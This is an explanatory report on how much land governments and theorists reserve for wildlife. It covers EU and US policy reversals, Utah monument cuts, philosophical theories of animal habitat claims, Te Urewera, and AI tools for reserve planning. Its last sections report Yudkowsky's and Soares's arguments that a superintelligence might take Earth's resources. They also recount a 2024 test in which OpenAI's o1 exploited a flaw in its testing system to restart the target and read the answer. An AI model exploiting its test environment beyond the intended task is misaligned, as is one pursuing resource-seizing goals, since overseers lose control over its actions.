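On 31 January the Commission proposed letting farmers meet the requirement by growing peas, beans or catch crops without pesticides on 7 percent of their arable land. After discussions with member governments, it lowered the share to 4 percent. The final rule took effect two weeks after the proposal and applied retroactively from 1 January, according to the European Commission's *European farmers exempted from rules on land lying fallow* (2024). In March the European Commission (2024) proposed removing the requirement altogether,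 citing the protests. The repeal became law in May. Its aim, according to a European Parliament summary, was to respond "effectively to the concerns expressed by farmers".

Lawmakers kept two related rules that cost farmers much less. Farmers must still preserve existing landscape features such as hedges, and they cannot cut hedges or trees while birds are nesting (CAP Reform, *What can we learn from the dismantling of GAEC 8?*, 2024). The repeal also obliged every member government to offer payments to farmers who choose to leave land fallow or create new features (text on EU Monitor). Generous enough payments could produce good habitat. But no minimum area remains, and a farmer with excellent soil will usually earn more from wheat. Fallow land is therefore likely to be where crops grow worst, much as national parks are often on high and stony ground.

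### The American 30 percent goal

A week after taking office, President Joe Biden set a goal of conserving at least 30 percent of American land and waters by 2030. The goal appeared in a section of the White House's *Executive Order on Tackling the Climate Crisis at Home and Abroad* (2021) that called for a report within 90 days on how to reach it, guidelines on what would count, and annual updates. The section did not reserve any land. Adashek estimated in *A Primer on Biden's 30 by 30 Plan* that roughly 12 percent of land, 11 percent of fresh water and 26 percent of the ocean were conserved at the time.

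Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) lists it in one line among many other cancelled orders, on subjects including schools and prisons. The National Law Review's *With Executive Orders, President Trump Reshapes Federal Environmental and Energy Policy* compares policies made by executive order to the straw houses in "The Three Little Pigs". The revocation did not remove protection from any land, because the order had not protected any. The reserves depended on other laws, and the government turned to some of those next.

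One of these laws is the Antiquities Act of 1906, which lets a president declare national monuments on federal land without asking Congress. Two large monuments in Utah have changed size with almost every change of president. The table gives their areas in square kilometres, converted from the acreages in Knox's *Judge reopens lawsuits challenging cuts of Bears Ears, Grand Staircase-Escalante* (2026) and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Modifies Two National Monuments, Restoring Sensible Land Management* (2026).

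| | Before December 2017 | After Trump's first cut | After Biden's restoration in 2021 | After the cut of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bears Ears | 5,500 | 920 | 5,500 | 490 |
| Grand Staircase-Escalante | 7,600 | 4,000 | 7,600 | 730 |

The July cuts removed about 90 percent of each monument. They also ended an agreement under which five tribes helped manage Bears Ears, according to *Trump Tries to Slash Bears Ears and Grand Staircase* (2026) by the Grand Canyon Trust, a conservation group that opposes the cuts.

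The administration argues that the Act protects "objects of historic or scientific interest" and the smallest area that will keep them safe. The White House says that earlier presidents stretched those words to cover whole landscapes and "biodiversity". On that reading, a president could protect a cliff dwelling and the ground around it but not the range of a herd of deer. The Supreme Court took a broader view in *Cappaert v. United States* (1976), when it held that a desert pool and the rare fish living in it were objects of scientific interest.

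Utah's government supports the cuts and says the excluded land is still protected. According to the Utah House of Representatives' *The State of Utah Applauds National Monuments Modifications* (2026), the land remains public and subject to other federal and state laws. This is true, but those laws allow many more uses, including mining and timber harvesting. Bill Clinton created Grand Staircase-Escalante partly to keep coal mines off the Kaiparowits Plateau, as the White House acknowledges in *Modifying the Grand Staircase-Escalante National Monument* (2026). The environmental groups that are suing say people have already filed mining claims on land outside the new boundaries.

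No court has yet decided whether a president can shrink a monument. The Justice Department advised in 1938 that presidents could not abolish one, but reversed that advice in 2025. Tribes and environmental groups sued over the 2017 cuts, but the judge paused their cases after Biden restored the boundaries. On 13 October 2026 Judge Tanya Chutkan reopened them and ordered the government to give 48 hours' notice before anyone disturbs the ground on the excluded land. Five tribes filed two more lawsuits on 18 November (Abourezk, 2026, *Tribes sue Trump administration over efforts to shrink Utah national monuments*). The tribes' lawyers argue that the Act lets a president create monuments but that the power to revoke them "lies with Congress alone".

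### Fishing in the marine monuments

At sea, the administration has kept the monuments' boundaries but loosened the fishing rules. In April 2025 Trump ordered a huge monument around remote Pacific islands reopened to commercial fishing. He did the same early in 2026 for a monument off the Atlantic coast, and in June for about 1.2 million square kilometres in and around three more Pacific monuments, according to Terra Daily's *Trump reinstates commercial fishing in protected Pacific waters*. The Center for American Progress' *Selling Out American Oceans* (2026) puts the total area affected by such moves at more than a million square miles, or 2.6 million square kilometres. The think tank is liberal and opposes the administration, but its total is consistent with the size of the monuments.

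The National Marine Fisheries Service tried to open the waters under the first of these orders by sending a letter to fishing companies. A Native Hawaiian group and two conservation groups sued, and in 2025 a federal court in Hawaii blocked the fishing because the agency had not followed the legal process for changing its regulations. The agency started that process on 9 November 2026 with a proposed rule. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Reignites Commercial Fishing Proposal for Pacific Marine Monument* (2026), the agency expects the fleet to save some fuel and travel time but not to catch more fish. The center, one of the groups that won the 2025 case, plans to sue again.

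Environmental groups are also challenging the reopening of the Atlantic monument. The government has asked a court in Washington to dismiss their lawsuit, arguing that fishing and scientific research can coexist there, as Law360's *Feds Say Fishing, Research Can Coexist In Marine Monument* reports.

### The global record of PADDD

The Utah cuts and the fishing orders are examples of PADDD, the legal downgrading, downsizing or abolition of protected areas. In *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters*, Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues (2019) compiled the most complete global record, finding 3,749 PADDD events in 73 countries between 1892 and 2018. Governments removed about 520,000 square kilometres from protection, an area larger than Spain, and weakened the rules on another 1.66 million. The area removed equals about 2 percent of the land protected or conserved by 2021, so most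 reserves have kept their legal status.

Golden Kroner and colleagues link 62 percent of the events to industrial-scale extraction and development, such as mines, dams and plantations, and another 28 percent to land claims and local resource use. Events in the second group are not necessarily bad. A government that returns part of a park to people it evicted decades earlier adds to the PADDD total, just as one that opens it to a copper mine does.

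Seventy-eight percent of the events took place after 2000. Governments may have become more willing to undo protection, but they also had many more reserves to undo, and recent laws are easier to find than those from 1920. Qin and colleagues cite an earlier count of just over 2,300 events in 56 countries up to 2016. New events alone cannot explain a 60 percent rise in two years, so much of the increase must have come from searching more archives, and the true number is probably higher still.

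The recent American decisions are large by these standards. The two Utah proclamations removed about 11,800 square kilometres, nearly as much as was removed worldwide in three average years between 1892 and 2018. The June 2026 fishing proclamation covers almost three-quarters as much area as all recorded downgrades combined.

### What kept a share in place

In the United States, far more attempts to weaken reserves are proposed than enacted. Golden Kroner and colleagues counted at least 737 proposals between 1944 and 2017, which would have affected 402,000 square kilometres, compared with 269 enacted events over a longer period. Many of those proposals needed a majority in Congress. A president who can act alone is quicker, as happened with the 30 percent goal and the Utah monuments. How much protection an ordinary law adds is less clear. Repealing the EU's fallow rule required the consent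 of the European Parliament and member governments, and both gave it within months.

Brazil's 80 percent requirement has lasted much longer, although it costs landowners far more than setting aside 4 percent of a wheat field. The government raised the share for Amazon forest from 50 to 80 percent in 1996, and Congress has never lowered it. Instead, Congress excused people who had broken the rule. The 80 percent figure survived partly because this was a less visible way to weaken the requirement. A cut to 50 percent would have been easy to explain to the public, whereas an exemption for farms below four "fiscal modules", the unit in the code, was not.

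Lawsuits have mostly delayed changes rather than prevented them for good. A judge's order for 48 hours' notice cannot stop a mine, but it gives the tribes' lawyers a chance to ask for an order that would. The Hawaii ruling kept commercial boats out for more than a year, but the agency can still open the same waters if it follows the correct procedure. Delay can be enough when the opponent has to leave office, as happened in 2021. Each case also needed plaintiffs who could claim that the change had harmed them, because American courts do not let animals sue. Nobody was in a similar position to defend skylarks when the EU dropped its fallow rule, because lawmakers were entitled to repeal it.

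Brazil's Forest Code tries to win support by giving some landowners a financial interest in it. Suppose a 1,000-hectare farm in the Amazon forest has 900 hectares of trees, 100 more than it needs. The owner can sell quotas for the extra 100 hectares to a farmer elsewhere in the biome who is 100 hectares short. The seller then earns money from standing forest and has a reason to want the law enforced, because nobody would buy quotas if everyone ignored it. Soterroni and colleagues estimate that such quotas could protect another 5.8 million hectares of undisturbed vegetation. But the buyer no longer has to replant anything, and some of the forest that earns quotas was never in danger.

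Bhutan's clause has the highest legal rank of the four and has also required the least sacrifice, so it is unclear which of the two explains its survival. A small sacrifice does not by itself guarantee that a protection will last. The Fisheries Service says American fleets would catch no more fish if the Pacific monument were opened to them, yet the government is trying to open it.

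## Treating habitat as something wild animals are owed

Several philosophers think wild animals have a claim of their own to the places where they live. On this view, a government that clears a forest wrongs the animals in it, even if every species there is safe somewhere else. The people who set up monuments, fallow strips and forest quotas instead treated land for wildlife as something humans choose to provide, usually to save a species or protect something people need, such as clean water.

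### Property rights for wild animals

In *Animal Property Rights*, the Australian philosopher John Hadley argues that the law should give wild animals property rights in their habitat, because they have basic needs that matter morally and can meet them only in suitable habitat. He starts from property as liberal democracies already practise it. Philosophers have traditionally justified property by labour (you own what you worked on) or by first occupancy (you own what you reached first). Hadley expects both arguments to fail for wild animals, although a beaver might qualify by labour and almost any wild animal by first occupancy.

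Animals cannot represent themselves in decisions about land, so Hadley borrows from the law on people with severe cognitive impairments, who may have a guardian to look after their interests. An animal's guardian would have a right to negotiate with any landholder whose plans put the animal at risk.

Suppose a landowner wants to build houses on 50 of 200 hectares of bush, and a group of wallabies feeds on 30 of those 50. Under Hadley's proposal, the wallabies' guardian could ask the owner to build elsewhere on the land or to leave the animals a strip of bush. The wallabies would have a guardian even if their species were too common for an endangered species law to help them.

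The theory implies no fixed percentage of land to reserve. Nearly all undeveloped land is some animal's habitat, so guardians could negotiate over almost all of it, but with no guarantee of saving any. Landholders would keep their title, and people's need for houses or food could still prevail.

This makes the proposal easy to accept but weak. The wallabies' guardian has nothing to bargain with, so a developer could go to every meeting, decline every request and start digging. Giving guardians a veto would solve that problem, but animals live on practically every building site, so it could stop most construction. Guardians might also disagree with one another, since foxes need rabbits to eat as well as land to live on.

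In a later chapter, also called *Animal property rights*, Hadley separates two versions of the theory. In one, basic justice requires habitat rights, so states must pass laws to secure them. The other supports the same rights without claiming that anyone owes them to the animals, which makes them more like a conservation policy. A parliament would probably find laws based on the second version easier to accept and to repeal.

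### Wild animals as sovereign communities

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka compare wild animals to nations rather than landowners. In *Zoopolis* (2011), they argue that all animals capable of feeling have certain basic rights, such as the right not to be killed or confined. An animal's further rights depend on its relationship with human society, as they explain in a reply to critics (Donaldson and Kymlicka 2013). In their view, dogs and cows share a society with people and should be citizens of it, while city pigeons should be residents with fewer rights and duties. Wild animals belong to their own communities and should have sovereignty over their territory.

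Will Kymlicka's argument that wild animals have a claim to land draws on international politics. In GBS Schweiz's interview *Will Kymlicka on Animal Denizens and Foreigners in the Wilderness*, he says that sovereignty protects a people from outsiders who would expel them, steal their resources or send pollution across the border. An invader cannot justify a conquest by promising to farm the land more productively. Kymlicka thinks wild animals have the same "right to place".

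*Zoopolis* draws the border roughly where it is today. People would keep their towns and farms but stop expanding into land they have not settled or developed. If people already use 57 percent of the land, as estimated, wild animals would keep 43 percent, which is close to Wilson's half. That share is simply what is left, so the same principle would have given them far more in 1700, and a country that keeps expanding for another 20 years before accepting it will owe them less.

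The principle makes some allowance for human need. Donaldson and Kymlicka think people owe animals justice only when they can respect it without endangering their own lives, so a community with nothing else to eat may still hunt. But the principle would be hard on poor countries that still have a lot of forest, because they would have to stop clearing it while countries that cleared theirs centuries ago kept their farms.

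In *Wild Animal Protectorates*, Hooley (2022) objects that the theory stretches the idea of sovereignty "beyond recognition". Elephants cannot guard a border or put a poacher on trial. Poachers are usually citizens of a human state, and Hooley thinks calling animals sovereign obscures that state's duty to stop them. He proposes treating wild animals' land as a protectorate, like a small country that a larger one is responsible for defending. The animals would depend on their protector's good behaviour, which is uncomfortable, but they already depend on humans in this way.

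### Ecological justice and the case for half

In *Ecological Justice and the Extinction Crisis* (2020), Anna Wienhues extends justice to plants as well as animals. The theory is "biocentric", meaning that every living thing counts, and "non-ranking", meaning that no kind of living thing counts for more than another.

In *Sharing the Earth*, Wienhues (2017) starts the argument from David Hume's view that questions of justice arise when goods are scarce enough to be worth dividing but not so scarce that dividing them is hopeless. People and other living things are arguably in that situation, because they all draw on one limited planet. They have to share "ecological space", which *Life in Common* defines as environmental resources, the benefits that ecosystems provide, and physical space.

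Wienhues also rejects the assumption that the Earth originally belonged to humanity, which would make every reserve a gift. Without that assumption, people have to justify how much of the planet they have taken.

In *Situating the Half-Earth proposal in distributive justice*, Wienhues treats Half-Earth as a question of fair division and considers what would make conservation just. People have claims to ecological space too, so a division that left some of them without enough to live on would also be unjust. Wienhues wants "global justice to humans and non-humans alike", which rules out evicting a poor community in the name of fairness to lions.

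It is hard to derive the 50 percent figure from this theory. Splitting the land in half would be fair if there were only two claimants, but people are one species and wildlife is millions. An equal share for each species would leave people with almost nothing, and so would an equal share for each living thing, since there are hundreds of trees for every person. Dividing the planet by need sounds more reasonable, but it requires working out how much land people and wildlife need. Biologists were already trying to do that, and their answers vary widely.

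Many people would also object to including plants. A fern has no experiences, so it is hard to explain how clearing it could wrong the fern itself. And a theory that does not rank living things gives little guidance to a warden who has to choose between a meadow and the deer eating it.

### How the beneficiary changes the share

The best choice of land depends on whom it is for. Suppose a government can afford one of two invented reserves:

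| | Ten desert springs | One grassland |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 10 km² | 500 km² |
| Species found nowhere else | 10 | 0 |
| Mammals, birds and fish at any one time | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |

Someone who wants to prevent extinctions should choose the springs. The pool in *Cappaert v. United States*, the case about a rare desert fish, shows how little space a species may need. The grassland is the better choice for housing as many individual animals as possible, since it has 50 times as many. A percentage target also favours the grassland because it is bigger.

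Whether land is reserved for species or for individual animals affects how much to reserve as well as where. By the species-area formula, each addition to the reserved land saves fewer species than the last. But the number of individual animals protected grows in proportion to the area if the extra land is similar, so reserving 50 percent instead of 30 protects about two-thirds more of them. A government that counted only individuals would have no obvious reason to stop at 50 percent, or at 80, until the burden on people became too great.

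That reasoning works only if the animals have lives worth living. If the average life on the grassland contains more suffering than happiness, the million animals there are a reason not to protect it.

### The objection from wild animal suffering

The Spanish philosopher Oscar Horta thinks most wild animals have bad lives. In a stable population, each pair leaves an average of two offspring that survive to breed. If a pair of frogs lays 1,000 eggs in a lifetime, about 998 of the offspring die before breeding. In *Debunking the idyllic view of natural processes* (2010), Horta argues that suffering in nature "vastly outweighs" happiness because most animals starve or are eaten alive soon after they come into existence. If so, doubling the size of a reserve would roughly double the number of short, bad lives.

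Horta (2013), in *Zoopolis, Intervention, and the State of Nature*, uses this against the sovereignty theory. Donaldson and Kymlicka accept some help for wild animals, as long as it does not disrupt the structure of their communities. Horta argues that this limit makes sense only if nature gives most animals good lives. If nearly every child in a human country died within days of birth, few people would tell its neighbours to stay out. In *Zoopolis*, Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that predation and hunger are the conditions in which wild communities live, and do not show that those communities have failed to govern themselves. This is a fair defence of the animals' competence, but it does not answer the objection about the young that die.

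Horta concludes that people should try to reduce wild animals' suffering by intervening in nature. The American essayist Brian Tomasik argues that destroying habitat generally reduces suffering because fewer animals are born, a conclusion conservationists like even less. His view implies that governments did better if they met their quotas by protecting rock and ice rather than rainforest.

The arithmetic of the 1,000 eggs is sound, but its implications depend on what young animals feel and for how long. Suppose 900 of the frogs' offspring die as eggs, before they can feel anything. Another 98 hatch and live for a week, and two become adults and live for three years. Of the 100 lives that involve any experience, 98 are short and end badly. Together, those 98 lives contain less than two years of experience, compared with six years for the two adults. If all 998 had hatched and lived for a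 week, their lives would add up to 19 years. Any conclusion would also require comparing a tadpole's last minutes with an adult frog's ordinary afternoon, but nobody knows how to do that, or whether a week-old tadpole feels pain at all.

Theory has not settled the question either. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng published a model in 1995 in which suffering probably exceeded enjoyment in nature. In 2019 Zach Groff and Ng found an error in it, and the corrected model allows either result. Horta is therefore much too confident in saying "vastly", though his critics have not shown that most wild lives are good.

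Donaldson and Kymlicka also reply that animals have an interest in running their own lives, apart from how pleasant those lives are. This is persuasive for a wolf or an elephant, which makes choices over many years, but less so for a fish larva that is eaten on its first day.

*Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable* accepts that suffering is a reason to act but argues that ecosystems are too complicated for anyone to predict whether a large intervention would reduce it. Removing wolves, for example, can let deer multiply until they starve. The same uncertainty is a reason not to clear a forest for the animals' sake. The pasture that replaces it will have mice, flies and worms of its own, and if the prediction is wrong, nobody can bring back a species that has died out.

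Smaller interventions are more promising. European governments have dropped baits from aircraft to vaccinate foxes against rabies, and some South African reserves give elephants contraceptives to limit their numbers. Horta (2018), in *Concern for Wild Animal Suffering and Environmental Ethics*, looks for points on which environmentalists and people worried about wild suffering might agree, and helping animals inside reserves in these ways is a plausible one. Contraception also reduces the number of early deaths because fewer animals are born. But wardens cannot treat every animal in very large populations, such as rainforest frogs, so these methods reach only a tiny fraction of the animals Horta is worried about.

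Present evidence about the welfare of individual animals is not enough for a government to decide whether to reserve 30 percent of its land or 50. Anyone who wants the larger share needs another reason, such as saving species, benefiting people or respecting the animals' claim to live where they already do.

### Te Urewera, a forest that owns itself

New Zealand has tried guardianship for a place, though not for individual animals. Te Urewera is the largest rainforest on the country's North Island and the homeland of the Tūhoe, a Māori people. The government made it a national park in 1954. Parliament later passed the *Te Urewera Act 2014* as part of a settlement for historical wrongs against the Tūhoe. The act ended the land's national park status, made Te Urewera a legal person, and transferred ownership of the land from the Crown (the state) to Te Urewera itself.

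A company is also a legal person and can own land. Like a company, Te Urewera "can only act through human agents" (New Zealand Parliament, *Te Urewera–Tūhoe Bill*, 2013). Ruru (2014), in *Tūhoe-Crown settlement*, calls the Act "legally revolutionary". The Act changed who owned the forest more than what people could do there. According to the New Zealand Government (2013), the level of protection still meets the IUCN's criteria for a national park.

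A board acts on Te Urewera's behalf. For the first three years, Tūhoe and the government each appointed four of its eight members. Since then, the trustees of Te Uru Taumatua, the Tūhoe tribal authority, have appointed six of its nine members, and the Minister of Conservation has appointed three. The chair must be one of the six. Members must promise not to pursue their own interests at Te Urewera's expense, but whoever appointed them can remove them at any time without giving a reason.

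The board tries to agree unanimously or by consensus. If it has to vote, a decision needs 80 percent of the members present, including at least two of the minister's appointees. When all nine attend, that means eight votes, so any two members can block a proposal. Under these rules, neither the Tūhoe nor the government can control the forest alone.

These guardians have much more power than Hadley's would, because they act for the owner. Anyone who wants to farm, hunt or run a business in Te Urewera needs their permission. Nobody can sell or mortgage the land, and only an Act of Parliament can remove any of it from Te Urewera.

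That last safeguard has failed in Te Urewera before. In 1895 the Crown agreed to create a reserve of 656,000 acres (about 2,650 square kilometres) there, which nobody could sell and local Māori would govern. The next year, Parliament passed a law to set it up. The Crown then delayed carrying out the law and undermined its protections, and Parliament repealed it in 1922, according to the historical account in the New Zealand Parliament's *Ngāti Ruapani mai Waikaremoana Claims Settlement Bill* (2026). Parliament could repeal the 2014 Act too, though doing so would break a settlement with the Tūhoe.

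In September 2026 Parliament added about 12,000 hectares to Te Urewera in a settlement with Ngāti Ruapani, a group centred on Lake Waikaremoana (New Zealand Government, *Crown settles with Ngāti Ruapani mai Waikaremoana*, 2026). Ngāti Ruapani had withdrawn from the Tūhoe negotiations in 2008 and wanted Crown land in their area to go to Te Urewera so that it would be safe for their descendants. The bill's explanatory note does not mention giving them any seats on the board.

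The Act protects native ecosystems rather than every animal. One of its principles is that, as far as possible, "introduced plants and animals are exterminated". In New Zealand this mostly means killing possums, stoats and rats, which eat native birds and their eggs. A possum needs habitat as much as a kiwi does, so under Hadley's theory it would also have a guardian, but in Te Urewera the guardian's job is to get rid of possums.

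### The dispute over the huts

Te Uru Taumatua and the Department of Conservation are jointly responsible by law for managing Te Urewera day to day, and must write a plan for it together each year. In practice Te Uru Taumatua does most of this work, and in July 2026 it was also taking over the lakeside holiday park, according to the Department of Conservation's *A new lease of life for Waikaremoana Holiday Park* (2026). Under the Act, each decides how much money to contribute, and they have to carry out the plan only as far as the money allows.

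In 2022 the board decided to remove the department's old huts from the forest. *Te Uru Taumatua withdraws Te Urewera hut court appeal* (de Bruin, 2025) reports that people acting for Te Uru Taumatua burned down 29 of the 53 huts in late 2022, with the support of the department's head. Wharenui Tuna, a Tūhoe man who had used the huts since childhood, won a court order to stop the demolition. Ten more huts burned down after that, but Te Uru Taumatua denied responsibility for those, according to RNZ (2023).

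In December 2023 the High Court ruled that the demolition of the huts was unlawful. Franks Ogilvie's *Case brief* (2025) explains that there had been no annual plan for two years because the Crown and Te Uru Taumatua could not agree on one. The judge refused to accept the plans they later approved for those years. He also held that the Act's principles, including the preservation of native wildlife, are binding. The board had considerable freedom in how to follow them, but neither it nor the Crown had tried to explain how burning the huts followed them.

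Scoop's *Te Urewera Board And Tūhoe Look To The Future After Court Resolution* reports that the court declared the decision unlawful in 2024 but declined to order anything stronger. The two sides dropped their appeals in 2025. Te Urewera had the legal right to sue throughout, but only through its board, which was one of the defendants. The forest's principles were enforceable because a human being who wanted to use the huts was willing to go to court.

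The huts mattered to wildlife because conservation workers used some of them as bases for trapping predators. The NZ Herald reports that one contractor told the court she lost her contract because the trappers had nowhere left to sleep. Tuna says pests are now overrunning the forest and bird numbers are falling. He may be right, but he was a party to the case and offered no counts. The department could not check his claim because it had held no data on pests or threatened species in Te Urewera since the settlement, one of its managers told the Gisborne Herald. He said Te Uru Taumatua accounted for its work to the board. Te Uru Taumatua's own trustees appoint two-thirds of the board's members.

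## Reserved shares chosen or guaranteed by AI

People still decide how much land to reserve for wildlife, but AI systems now help by finding fishing boats in radar images, and they can also propose which land to protect and sort through government pledges. Writers on advanced AI have also considered a future in which AI systems control most of the world's resources and people live on whatever share those systems leave them.

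### How CAPTAIN chooses land

*Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2022) introduced CAPTAIN, a program that picks land to protect within a budget. It uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts itself to score higher. CAPTAIN trains in simulations because nobody can test thousands of reserve networks on a real country.

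Each simulated country is a grid of cells that can hold thousands of species and millions of individual organisms, which reproduce, spread and die. Over time people disturb more of the land and the climate changes, and some species tolerate this much better than others. The simulation runs in steps:

1. The program surveys the grid. For each block of 25 cells it records features such as the number of rare species, the number of species that no reserve contains yet, and the price of the block compared with the money left.
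2. A neural network turns those features into a score for each block.
3. The program protects the block with the highest score, if the budget allows. Human disturbance there falls to a low level and never rises again, although the climate keeps changing.
4. Populations grow or shrink, and the next step begins.

The reward depends on how many species avoid extinction. During training, the software makes small random changes to the neural network, runs whole simulations with each version, and adjusts the network toward the versions that scored best.

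With a complete survey at every step, CAPTAIN protected an average of 26 percent more species across 250 simulations than a program that chose land at random. The improvement was 24.9 percent with only lists of species, including the kinds of mistakes volunteers make, and 20 percent with a single perfect survey at the start. Frequent rough surveys may therefore be more useful than one excellent survey.

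Silvestro and colleagues also compared CAPTAIN with Marxan, the most widely used program for planning reserves, giving both the same budget. When the programs had to choose all the land at once, CAPTAIN did better in 64 percent of simulations and prevented 9.2 percent more species loss on average. When they chose one block at a time, it did better in 77.2 percent, with 18.5 percent less species loss.

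These simulations favoured CAPTAIN because it had trained on simulations of the same kind, and because planners normally use Marxan for a different task, finding the cheapest way to meet a fixed target. A test with data from Madagascar was closer to real use. It covered 1,517 tree species found nowhere else, on a map of 22,394 squares, with a budget to protect at most a tenth of the squares. The goal was to protect at least 10 percent of every species' range. CAPTAIN achieved this in 68 percent of runs and Marxan in at most 2 percent.

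That gap looks enormous partly because a run failed if even one species fell short. The median species had 22 percent of its range protected under CAPTAIN's plans and 14 percent under Marxan's, a solid but much smaller improvement. The test also measured how much of each range would be inside reserves, not whether any trees would survive there. And CAPTAIN's simulations assume that protection works perfectly from the first day, which few real reserves have managed. The 2022 results are an early sign that reinforcement learning can choose land well, but reserves also need money for rangers.

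### What the program is rewarded for

Silvestro and colleagues trained other versions of CAPTAIN with different rewards. The results depended heavily on what the reward measured:

| Reward | Result compared with choosing land at random |
|---|---|
| Species saved | 26 percent more species protected |
| Commercial value of the species saved | 10.9 percent fewer species lost |
| Area protected | 27.6 percent more land protected, 13.6 percent more species lost |

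The version that maximised area bought the cheapest cells. Suppose a planner has $60 million, and a plateau cell costs $5 million while a lowland forest cell costs $15 million. The plateau cells all have the same four species, but each lowland cell has ten species found in no other cell. A program rewarded for area buys 12 plateau cells and protects four species, while one rewarded for species buys four lowland cells and protects 40.

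Silvestro and colleagues warn that maximising protected area can lead to substantial species loss. Their figures support the slightly weaker conclusion that a program maximising area did no better for species than one choosing land at random, because the difference in losses between the two was not statistically significant. Governments that fill their quotas with rock and ice are following the same incentive to maximise area, and software that finds them the cheapest land could make the problem worse.

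In November 2026 the team published a version that chooses land to restore (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*). They had it restore about 30 percent of a simulated region over 30 steps, to match the percentage in the Kunming-Montreal framework's restoration target. They trained five versions, which all restored the same area but differed in how much of the reward came from storing carbon and how much from reducing extinction risk.

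The version rewarded only for carbon reduced the extinction risk of 30 percent of species, while the other four, which gave biodiversity at least some weight, did so for 71 to 76 percent. Putting more weight on biodiversity reduced the gain in carbon storage, though moderately at first. Carbon storage rose by 24 percent under the carbon version and by 11 percent under the version that ignored carbon, with the mixed versions in between. The same 30 percent of the land could therefore help more than twice as many species, depending on what the designers rewarded.

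Part of that improvement follows from how the simulation measures risk. A species automatically moves to a safer category when restored cells contain enough of its natural range, unless its overall range is shrinking. The simulation also removes all human disturbance from a cell as soon as the program selects it. Comparing the versions is still informative because they all used the same generous assumptions, but a real restoration project is unlikely to rescue three-quarters of the species in a region.

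People also have to decide how much each species counts. In the 2026 version, a critically endangered species has 64 times the weight of one in no danger. Someone who cared about individual animals might reject weights like these, and more training would not settle the disagreement. Silvestro (2024), in *We built an AI tool to help set priorities for conservation in Madagascar*, accepts this and says that people, not software, must deal with distributing resources fairly.

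*Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a later paper by the team (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues), proposes a way to include local people's views. Residents could choose between alternative plans, mark places such as sacred sites on a map, or comment in their own words. The software would convert these responses into a second reward and add it to the one for biodiversity. The team has not yet tested the design in real communities.

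Averaging people's views could let a large group outvote a small one. Suppose three villages rate two plans out of ten. Plan A gets 9, 9 and 1, and Plan B gets 5, 5 and 5. Plan A has the higher average, but it may take away the third village's hunting grounds. Silvestro and colleagues would instead choose the plan under which the worst-off group does best, which here is Plan B.

Only people count as groups under this rule. Animals appear in the other part of the reward, as extinction risks, and a planner sets how heavily that part weighs against the residents' views. A designer could add wildlife as another group whose score must not fall too low, much as Hadley would give wallabies a guardian. But animals cannot rate the plans, so somebody would have to invent their ratings.

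### Using a language model to read national targets

AI can also help outsiders check what governments have promised. PBL, the Dutch agency that added up the pledges on Target 3, used a language model to read 2,208 national targets from 140 Parties, covering 13 of the framework's 23 targets. Immerzeel and colleagues had seven or eight questions about each of the 13, so without the model they would have had to answer roughly 13,000 questions about texts in six languages.

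The researchers' software cut each country's text into passages and found those closest in meaning to the question. The language model received only these passages and a list of possible answers, and had to choose from the list and explain its choice. One question was whether a government mentioned conserving land, inland waters, coasts or the sea. The researchers asked every question 15 times and accepted an answer if the model gave it at least eight times.

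They also interviewed 25 experts, some of whom pointed out surprising results, and revised the questions. Then they tested the final version on a sample of 40 questions. Three researchers answered each one separately and settled disagreements by discussion. The model's answer matched theirs exactly in 22 cases, partly in seven and not at all in 11.

An exact match in 55 percent of cases is poor for a system that was supposed to replace human readers. Immerzeel and colleagues are still confident in the overall patterns, which they found agreed with the CBD's own analysis. But the model was often stricter than the researchers, and mistakes in the same direction do not cancel out in a global percentage as random ones tend to. Asking the model 15 times does not correct a mistake it makes every time. The true share of governments that mention Indigenous territories, for instance, may therefore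 be higher than the 33 percent that PBL reports.

Some mistakes may also come from the instructions. One question on restoring ecosystems included a sample answer in which a pledge to restore 30 percent "of the country" did not count as mentioning land. A model that followed this example would misread the pledge of a landlocked country. The pledges are so vague that the researchers themselves needed several meetings to agree on their own answers. The texts also do not show which of the policies they describe already exist. A language model can sort thousands of pledges in a few days, but someone still has to check whether governments kept them.

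### Whether a superintelligence would spare the Earth

In each of these projects, people own the land and the AI advises them. These roles could be reversed if people build a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at almost everything. Some optimists expect it to leave the Earth alone because the rest of the solar system is so large. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that such a system would probably kill everyone, disputes this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth.

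The gap would be tiny. If r is the Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun, the fraction of sunlight that reaches the Earth is

πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is less than one part in two billion. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Yudkowsky points out that Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he would hardly notice the loss. A small loss makes it easier to do something one already wants to do, but it does not make one want to do it.

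Yudkowsky also rejects the hope that people could pay for their sunlight by trading with AI. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In his example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to supply itself with hot dogs and buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If each makes more of what it is comparatively good at and they trade, they need only 25 and 45. But this shows only that trading is better for both than leaving each other alone. Freedonia might gain more by taking Sylvania's land, as European settlers did in the Americas. Similarly, people stopped keeping most of their horses once cars could do the work, because a horse's labour was no longer worth the cost of its hay.

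The argument assumes that some AI will want all the sunlight it can get. Yudkowsky expects this because companies train AI on ever harder problems, which rewards persistence. He describes a security test of OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, in which the computer that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the testing system, started a new copy of the target and had it print the answer. This is good evidence of persistence but weak evidence of a desire for resources, since o1 was only finishing the task it had been given. Yudkowsky argues more convincingly that if one company built an AI that was content with a few solar panels, that company or a competitor would build a more ambitious one.

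### How much an AI would have to care

Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares had made a similar case a year earlier in *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023). He argues that a completely indifferent AI would use up the living world for energy along with everything else. It might also see people as a danger, because they could build a second superintelligence to compete with it. Soares notes that some horses survived the invention of the car because people like horses, and says that an AI that liked people the same way would spare them.

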